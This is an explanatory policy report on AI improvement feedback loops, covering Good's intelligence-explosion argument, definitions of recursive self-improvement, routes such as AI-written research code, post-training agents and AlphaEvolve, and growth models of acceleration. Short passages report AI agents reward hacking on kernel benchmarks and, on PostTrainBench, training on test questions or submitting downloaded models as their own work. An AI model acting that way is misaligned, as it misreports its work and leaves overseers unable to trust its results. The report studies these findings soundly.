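# Feedback loops in AI improvement: how they form and how policy could discourage them

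## What is an AI improvement feedback loop?

An AI improvement feedback loop is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then help develop the ones after them. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s. It became a practical matter in the mid-2020s, when companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began to hand large parts of their programming and research to the models they build. Some researchers think the loop could make AI progress much faster within a few years, without more people or chips. Others think improvements will get harder to find about as quickly as AI gets better at finding them. Governments need to know which view is right because safety testing, legislation and international negotiation take months or years, and a sharp acceleration in AI could happen too fast for them to keep up.

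### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are large neural networks: programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct fragments more likely. The resulting model has a broad grasp of language, facts and computer code but is a poor assistant. Post-training then makes it useful. Developers show the model examples of good answers, adjust it towards answers that people or other models rate highly, and set it problems in mathematics or programming where a computer can check the solution. The model makes many attempts at these problems, and training strengthens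 whatever led to the successful ones. Training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

Because a long training run is expensive, researchers first try out ideas at a small scale. They might change the network's design or the mix of data, train a small model, and keep the change if it looks likely to work at full size. They also evaluate models during and after training, for ability and dangerous behaviour. Then the company's own staff start to use the new model, often before the public can. This closes the loop, because the new model writes code and runs experiments for the next round.

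In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the human side of this work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and pick the next idea. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies, and Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified. It also reports a large remaining gap in judgement about which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, and people still make most of those choices.

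All of these steps run on compute, or computing power, which has three uses in AI development. Training compute is used to train the final model, experimental compute is used to test research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or for the company's own research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10%. They found no public data on how much inference compute companies devote to research.

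A successful experiment often raises algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Halving the compute doubles the efficiency. By their figures, the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an efficiency gain of roughly 2.5-fold a year. Estimates for the whole training process, including post-training, range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, so nobody outside the companies knows the rate very precisely.

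The other quantity that matters is research labour, the combined work of people and AI systems, counted in units of human researchers. A company can add to it by hiring, running more copies of its models, or switching to models that are more capable or cheaper to run. Frontier developers now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research at about today's running costs, a single frontier developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

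Suppose a model proposes and tests a change that makes training more efficient. The developer then trains a more capable model on the same chips. The developer uses this new model inside the company to look for the next efficiency gain, and it supplies more research labour than its predecessor did. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. How long the next gain will take is uncertain, because a better researcher may need just as much time to solve a harder problem.

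### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The classic argument that such a loop must run away comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Alan Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's first description of the mechanism to 1959. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby. People would educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected an "explosive" development of science to follow, far faster than any before, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

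*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the famous description of this loop. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. He concluded directly from this that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that people would never need to invent anything again.

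Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, found that the argument depends on a further assumption, which he named the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If improvements instead become harder to find, a 10% gain in one generation might allow only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still design a better one, as Good supposed, but the total improvement would level off at about 21% and there would be no explosion.

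Chalmers did not think this defeated the argument, because the thesis would only need to hold for a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred, if the result were far beyond human intelligence. Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders have never shown that rapid growth would last even that long. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch.

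Thorstad is right that those who predict an explosion bear the burden of proof, but the fishing comparison does not settle whether one will happen. A fleet that grows fast enough can catch more fish each day even as the fish become harder to catch. Similarly, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AI progress can accelerate in calendar time even while further improvements demand more work. The outcome depends on whether research labour grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, which can only be determined by measurement.

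### Loop, automation, acceleration, explosion

Public debate often treats four different things as one.

- A feedback loop exists when the output of a process returns to it as an input.
- Full automation of AI research means that AI systems do all the research and engineering work on new AI systems.
- Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.
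- An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

Feedback loops are common, and most do not have dramatic effects. Computer chips are a good example. Engineers design chips with software that runs on computers, and better chips run better design software, so each generation helps to produce the next. For decades the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. If the loop had been enough to cause acceleration, a constant number of researchers would have produced doublings at shorter and shorter intervals. Instead, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The feedback surely helped, but it was not enough to keep the pace steady, and the industry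 made up the difference by hiring more researchers.

The economist Robin Hanson made a more general version of this observation in *Fund UberTool?*, an essay about a fictional company whose tools improve one another. He argued that such "storms of mutual improvement" happen often and usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. This history gives some reason to doubt that any particular loop will run away. AI might still be an exception because, as Chan and colleagues argue, AI systems could replace researchers on a growing share of tasks, whereas chip design software helps human engineers. Each advance in AI would then speed up a larger part of the work.

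Even fully automating AI research would not necessarily accelerate it. If a company replaced all its researchers with AI systems that did the same work at the same cost, its research would move no faster on the day of the switch. It would accelerate afterwards only if later systems added research labour faster than the remaining problems got harder. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish automation from "automatability", the point at which AI could do the work as well as people at the same cost. A company might pass that point and still keep its human researchers, because it is slow to reorganise or because a regulation requires them.

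Acceleration does not require full automation, because the definition holds the number of human researchers constant, not at zero. A laboratory with a fixed staff of a thousand would meet the definition if its progress sped up each year only because its AI systems improved. Today's rapid progress does not prove that this is happening, because the outside inputs are also growing very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In the mathematical model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), acceleration begins when the feedback becomes strong enough to amplify itself, whatever level of intelligence the systems have reached.

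An acceleration can also fall short of an explosion because it is slight or stops early. For instance, if AI systems mainly improve the low-level routines that run on the chips, and those routines already reach half of their possible efficiency, further improvement can at most double their efficiency.

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in the looser sense given above, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chalmers recounts an old thought experiment that shows how this could happen in theory. Machines as capable as people take two years to double computing speed. Running twice as fast, they double it again in one year, then in six months, then in three. These intervals add up to only four years, even though there are infinitely many of them. Chalmers acknowledged that physics rules out infinite speed.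 The looser meaning is more useful for policy, because ten years of progress in six months would be hard enough to handle.

### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Much of the writing on this subject uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but writers disagree about what it covers. Its origin is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing it from 2001 onwards, as an extension of Good's argument. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) applied it to a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. He called human culture weakly self-improving, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but the brains that do the learning stay the same. He said a seed AI would be strongly self-improving, because its changes would raise the intelligence of the system making them.

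Yudkowsky expected an intermediate stage before this, in which AI has taken over a significant portion of the work but progress still depends almost entirely on the creativity of human programmers. Anthropic's account of its own laboratory in mid-2026 describes a similar stage.

Computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea its strictest mathematical form in the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code if it can first prove that the change is beneficial (*Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, 2026). Current usage has moved away from a single program that edits itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows the "self" to be a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement.

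The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of the work AI must do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts any process in which AI facilitates its own research and development, and the resulting systems then facilitate it more. In an essay, Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says no such system exists yet. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its progress, and Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the essay. Jack Clark, who co-wrote it, has since called full autonomy the "maximalist" version and a compounding speed-up of the laboratories' productivity the "prosaic" one, according to quotations collected in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). *From Grind to Grasp* defines the loop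 by its results, regardless of who does the work. Each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue along a sequence of systems.

In this report, an AI improvement feedback loop is a process in which AI systems help develop more capable successors, which then do the same, however much of the work people still do. The report uses separate terms for full automation and self-sustaining acceleration. The choice of definition matters for drafting rules because a law that used Anthropic's definition would apply to no company today, while one that used this broad definition could cover the daily work of every frontier developer.

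## Through which routes does AI speed up its own development?

AI can help produce its successors in at least seven ways, and some are much faster than others. The table gives the approximate length of one cycle for each, from the AI's work to an improvement that researchers can use in the next round.

| Route | What improves | Time for one cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research code | How quickly researchers can set up and repair experiments | Hours to days |
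| Experiments | Methods for training models | Hours for a small test, months if the result needs a full training run |
| Training data and environments | The next model's skills | About a day for a small model, probably weeks or months for a frontier model |
| Low-level code | The work that existing chips can do | Days to weeks |
| Agent software | The work that an existing model can do | Hours to days |
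| Chips | The speed and number of chips | A year or more for a design, several years for a factory |
| Revenue | Money for compute, data and staff | Months to years |

### Writing and debugging research code

To test an idea, a researcher needs code that implements it, connects to the data and runs on thousands of chips without crashing. AI agents can now do much of this work. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix that let the jobs run again. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

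Better code improves a model indirectly, by letting researchers test more ideas. Someone still has to check the work, and human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so the company has automated part of that too. It calculates that its Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website.

### Choosing and running experiments

AI is strongest at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic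 warns that these speed-ups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so nobody should expect real training runs to get 52 times faster. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the size of any single speed-up.

Anthropic has also let agents run a more open-ended project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses, shared their findings and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which limits its use in building the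 next large model.

The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared the AI's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the AI's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the AI's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

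### Making data and training environments

Post-training needs good examples to imitate and problems to practise on, and models can produce both. A developer can train its next model on the current model's successful solutions. Models can also help build training environments, simulated workspaces with a task, some tools and a program that scores the result. A more capable model can solve harder problems, so it can give its successor more advanced material. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think better filtering of pre-training text gives a one-time boost, while companies may be able to keep expanding and automating the supply of post-training data.

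An agent that could manage all of post-training alone would automate a large part of AI development. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this by giving them a small base model, which has only been pre-trained, and asking them to raise its score on one benchmark. Each agent had ten hours, one high-end chip and internet access, but no starter code or data. The test used four base models and seven benchmarks.

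In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a base model from Google to write short Python programs. It found a public dataset of about 200,000 programming examples and wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test questions. Its first training run timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and added a missing configuration file, and the model scored 28.7% on the test. In the remaining time, Claude trained it on 30,000 examples and the score reached 37.3%, up from zero at the start. Using Claude cost $4.62.

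The table shows the March 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest overall score, averaged over the four base models. The official models are the versions that the base models' own developers post-trained.

| Benchmark (scores in %) | Base model | Base model shown a few examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
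| School arithmetic | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Python programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent tripled the base models' average score, but this was still less than half the official models' average. Even this result overstates what the agent's training achieved, because base models often fail by not answering in the expected format, and a few worked examples in the prompt can correct that without any training. Except on function calling, the models Claude trained did about as well as base models given such examples, or worse.

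Agents sometimes beat professionals on narrow targets. An agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought one of Google's base models to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. The agent only had to raise one score, while Google had to make its model good at many things. Average scores were also rising fast, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later.

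These scores are several model generations old. By November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) was using the benchmark to compare newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol with agents built specifically for post-training. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), several of these specialised agents have raised scores by giving the work more structure, for example by systematically comparing data sources or by diagnosing a model's weaknesses and generating data to correct them. RSI-Dojo produces many post-training tasks for agents to practise on. Developers can then train a model on records of those attempts to make it better at training models.

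### Faster low-level code and cheaper inference

AI can also get more out of the chips a company already owns. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator program that scores each attempt. A language model proposes changes, the system compiles and scores the results, and the best correct programs go into a database that the model draws on for its next attempts. Some selection methods also preserve variety to keep the search from settling too early on one approach.

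Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had made one kernel, a low-level routine that chips run repeatedly, 23% faster. The kernel multiplies large tables of numbers during the training of Google's Gemini models, and the change cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so this is a complete but weak feedback loop. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

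Similar improvements can reduce the compute needed for inference. If a model takes half as much compute to run, a developer can run twice as many research agents on the same chips. These gains arrive quickly because the developer can install faster code without training a new model.

People still do much of the work around an automated search. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers first had to design the task and run a small search. They then investigated why the designs did worse on fresh data than on the measure AlphaEvolve was optimising, ran a larger search and fixed new computing bottlenecks.

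### Better agent software around a fixed model

An AI agent is a model plus a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, stores its notes, runs its code and selects what to try next. Improving the harness doesn't require a new training run, so this route has one of the shortest cycles.

The fullest public experiment on this comes from Weco AI, a company that makes research agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with a simple research agent and had a second agent repeatedly rewrite its code. They tested each new version on three kinds of task: training machine-learning models, solving optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents. The research agent always used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap Google model, and the rewriting agent always used Claude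 Opus 4.7, so any improvement had to come from the harness.

Every version had the same dollar budget for each task, so none could win by spending more. Each version could see its scores on public data while it worked. The experimenters then graded its final solution on hidden data, and the system kept a rewrite only if its average hidden grade was the best so far. The hidden grades mattered because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran well enough to be graded had beaten the current best version on the visible scores.

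In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two repeat runs also produced improvements, but one kept only two rewrites and the other four.

Most of the useful changes dealt with problems that human engineers would recognise. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put the full history of its attempts into every prompt. The final version switches between five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and regularly continues its best solution under a different strategy. It also replaces the full history with a short summary, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on some tests and left more money for further attempts. When at least 15% of its attempts fail, it adds recent error messages to the prompt. One rewrite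 repaired a faulty scoring script. Another added a rule against choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but the rule never affected which solution was chosen.

The experimenters then tried the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. Higher is better in every row.

| Benchmark | Original agent | Version 47 | Version 85 (final) | Weco's human-built agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
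| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| Machine-learning research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The gains over the original agent transferred to all four, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. The final version's lead over the human-built agent is clear only in programming contests. Its lead in forecasting is large but rests on three runs of a single task, and the differences on the other two are small enough to be noise.

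The new harness also helped other models. On programming contests, the cheap Gemini model scored 1,858 with the final harness and a larger budget, beating the much more expensive Claude Fable 5, which scored 1,796 with the original harness. But in machine-learning competitions, Fable 5 gained nothing measurable from the new harness.

The experimenters also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. They asked the agents for faster kernels, then put those kernels into real training programs. A kernel counted as a hack if it looked faster in isolation but crashed in the real program or lost more than half its speed advantage there. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, although nobody had selected for less hacking. The rate for Weco's human-built agent was 39%.

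Progress appears to have been levelling off, although Srikanth and colleagues call the result a sustained trend. Between versions 47 and 85, the score in programming contests kept rising while the other three barely moved. The experimenters also ran six 50-step searches starting from version 47, with version 47 doing the rewriting in three and the human-built agent doing it in the other three. The two groups reached average grades of 0.780 and 0.782, almost the same as the first run's 0.778. The searches may have been approaching the limit of what this model could do with this budget on these tasks.

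Those extra searches were the only ones in which an improved agent worked on its own successors. In the main run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting, so the gains never improved the rewriting itself. For the process to accelerate, improved agents would have to be better at improving agents, and three searches per group were too few to show whether they were. The experiment shows that AI can produce useful, general improvements to agent software in about a week, but it gives no evidence yet of acceleration.

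### Designing and producing chips

AlphaEvolve has also contributed to Google's AI chips (TPUs). In 2025 it proposed a change to a circuit, and Google's engineers put it into an upcoming chip after verifying that the circuit still worked. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's update on the project, reports that by May 2026 the system had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described this as AI that runs on TPUs helping to design their successors. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months.

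Software that designs a circuit in two days does little to shorten the loop through hardware. Google still needs a year or more to finish the rest of the chip, have it manufactured and install it in data centres before the chip can help train a better model. Increasing chip production can take even longer, because a new factory needs specialised equipment and several years of construction.

### Revenue that buys more compute

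AI also speeds up its own development by making money. A more capable model attracts more customers and investors, whose money the company can spend on chips, data and researchers for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop could in theory produce a self-sustaining acceleration even if AI didn't help with research, provided each improvement brought in enough money to pay for a larger one.

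Some say that AI revenue is already paying for more compute, and so for further AI development, within individual companies. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and much faster at some, such as Anthropic. Most of their spending still comes from outside investors, though, so it depends on what people expect AI to earn later. A single company can get more compute within months by renting chips or outbidding its rivals, but the world's total compute can grow only as fast as factories, data centres and power supplies expand.

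The wider economy shows little sign of the same loop so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

### Why easily checked work improves first

Many of the largest gains above came from tasks in which a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. Developers can train a model on millions of such problems without paying people to mark the answers. The trained model can then make hundreds of attempts at a task and keep the best, even if most fail. If a person had needed a day to judge each of the 2,500 probe designs that AlphaEvolve tried, the search would have taken almost seven years.

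Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with things like faster inference, and less with new model architectures. Developers can check in seconds whether a new kernel is faster, but verifying a new architecture takes a great deal of compute, because one that looks good in a small model may fail in a large one.

Easy checking is not enough by itself. Agents on PostTrainBench made almost no progress on competition mathematics, even though its answers are as easy to check as function calls. Ten hours on one chip may be enough to teach a small model to fill in a function call correctly but not to make it good at mathematics. Agents can also cheat on automatic checks. Some trained on the test questions, and others downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own work. When a separate AI judge detected cheating, the experimenters replaced the agent's score with the base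 model's.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

If AI improves first at work that is easy to check, it might speed up AI research without improving nearly as fast at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues represent this by dividing AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. Gains in algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate while the effect on the economy stayed modest, for instance because there is too little data for AI to learn most other jobs.

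They call this a strong simplification. Much of mathematics and programming is also easy to check, so a "narrow" acceleration would probably transform those fields as well. It could also spread further, because an AI system that is only good at optimising algorithms might discover a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples. Broad capabilities would then catch up quickly.

Economic statistics could therefore be a poor warning system for governments. A company's research could accelerate sharply before employment or productivity figures showed anything unusual.

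### Growth spurts

Even an acceleration in algorithmic efficiency may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others, and they show how this could produce a "growth spurt" that later stalls. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If the compute costs of the two processes add up, overall efficiency A is given by

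1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI cannot improve and A₂ that of the process it can. Each fraction is the cost of one process. Let A₁ be 5 and A₂ be 1.25, so that the costs are 0.2 and 0.8 and the total is 1. The table shows what happens if AI doubles A₂ again and again.

| Doublings of A₂ | Cost of process 1 | Cost of process 2 | Total cost | Overall efficiency A | Gain from this doubling |
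| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 4.44 | 11% |

The first two doublings make training 2.5 times as efficient. The next three together add less than another doubling, and overall efficiency can never exceed five times its starting level, however good AI becomes at the second process. In a real example, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel by 23%, which cut training time by only 1%. The kernel therefore accounted for roughly a twentieth of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

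A few months of rapid acceleration would therefore not prove that it will last. The acceleration would continue if AI also began to improve the process that had become the bottleneck, and a series of such spurts could sustain fast progress for a long time. The most important improvements to watch are probably those that are expensive to test, such as new architectures, because AI has so far helped with them least.

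## When does the loop accelerate, and when does it fade?

Economists have a standard formula for the race between growing research labour and increasingly difficult problems. Charles Jones, who also worked on the Moore's law study described above, introduced it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is research labour, human and AI combined. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which quality rises. The two Greek letters are numbers that researchers have to estimate from data:

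- λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, doubling the researchers helps less, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other.
- β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time the software doubles in quality.

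Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ / A^β. This rate rises with research labour and falls as software improves, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. The growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when software grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 1.5, a research workforce that grows 10% a year can keep software improving by about 15% a year.

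So far, the extra labour has to come from outside, usually through hiring. Full automation changes this. If AI does all the research, halving the compute needed to run it doubles the number of researchers, so E doubles whenever A doubles. The growth rate then becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), which allows three outcomes:

- If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates.
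- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Progress fades, although it never quite stops.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three subfields of AI research, which makes r about 1.39. When software doubles, research labour doubles too, which by itself would make research about 2.64 times as fast (2^1.40). But further improvements are also about 2.01 times as hard to find (2^1.01). Progress therefore runs 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long.

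They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast better software reduces the compute needed for training. The table shows the results. For comparison, the last two columns swap the values of λ and β, which lowers r to 0.72.

| Doubling | Months it takes (r = 1.39) | Months since start | Months it takes (r = 0.72) | Months since start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
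| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 7.7 | 18.1 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 41.5 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 22.7 | 81.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 39.0 | 150.4 |

With the higher r, software becomes 512 times better (nine doublings) in about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. With the lower r, the same nine doublings take twelve and a half years, and progress slows to less than a tenth of its original speed.

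Yet the two cases look similar at first. The second doubling comes after 8 months in one and 10 months in the other. Researchers could easily miss this difference because measurements of AI progress are imperfect.

The 17-month estimate also depends on an unusually high λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. The research organisation Forethought uses 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). If λ were 0.6 and r still 1.39, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, and progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast. Although r determines whether progress accelerates, how sharply it does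 so depends on the difference between λ and β. People who agree on r can therefore still disagree about whether governments would have 17 months or about three years.

### Several loops at once

Better software supplies more AI labour for research, changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and can bring in money for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues combine such effects using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one of its inputs rises by 1%.

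The strength of a route with several steps is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5%, the route has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. One weak step therefore weakens the whole route, and a step with an elasticity of zero reduces its strength to zero. The result doesn't depend on the scale used for capability, which has no natural unit. Stretching the scale raises the elasticity of the step into capability and lowers that of the step out of it by the same factor.

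They then add up the strengths of all the routes that lead from the current software back to the speed of improvement. Progress accelerates if the sum is above 1, because software that is 1% better then improves more than 1% faster. The standard model has two routes. The direct effect of existing software has a strength of 1 − β, and the effect through AI labour has a strength of λ. In the 17-month example, these are −0.01 and 1.40, for a sum of 1.39.

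This simple sum works when software is the only thing that accumulates. Chips and data accumulate too, and each can speed up the growth of the others. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) derived a general condition for such cases in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* Their method uses a matrix, a square table that shows how strongly each accumulating input speeds up the growth of every other. Here is a made-up example with two inputs:

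| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of software improvement | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| Speed of chip improvement | +0.5% | +0.6% |

Neither software nor chips could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both get 1% better, each then improves 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1% faster, so together they do accelerate. This combined strength, 1.1, is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix. The eigenvalue takes more work to calculate for less symmetrical tables, but growth still accelerates if it is above 1.

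According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and his co-authors found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks were hard to automate. "Explosion" here strictly means growth to infinity in finite time. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow down the rest.

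Revenue can also push a weak loop over the threshold. When Cunningham and colleagues include it, they add the strength of the research loop to the strength of the routes by which revenue from better AI funds more chips and data. A research loop with a strength of 0.8 would fade by itself but would accelerate if those routes added another 0.3. They roughly estimate that today's research loop is still below the threshold. The eigenvalue doesn't measure how soon a loop will accelerate, so a loop that includes new chip factories could exceed the threshold and still take many years to accelerate noticeably.

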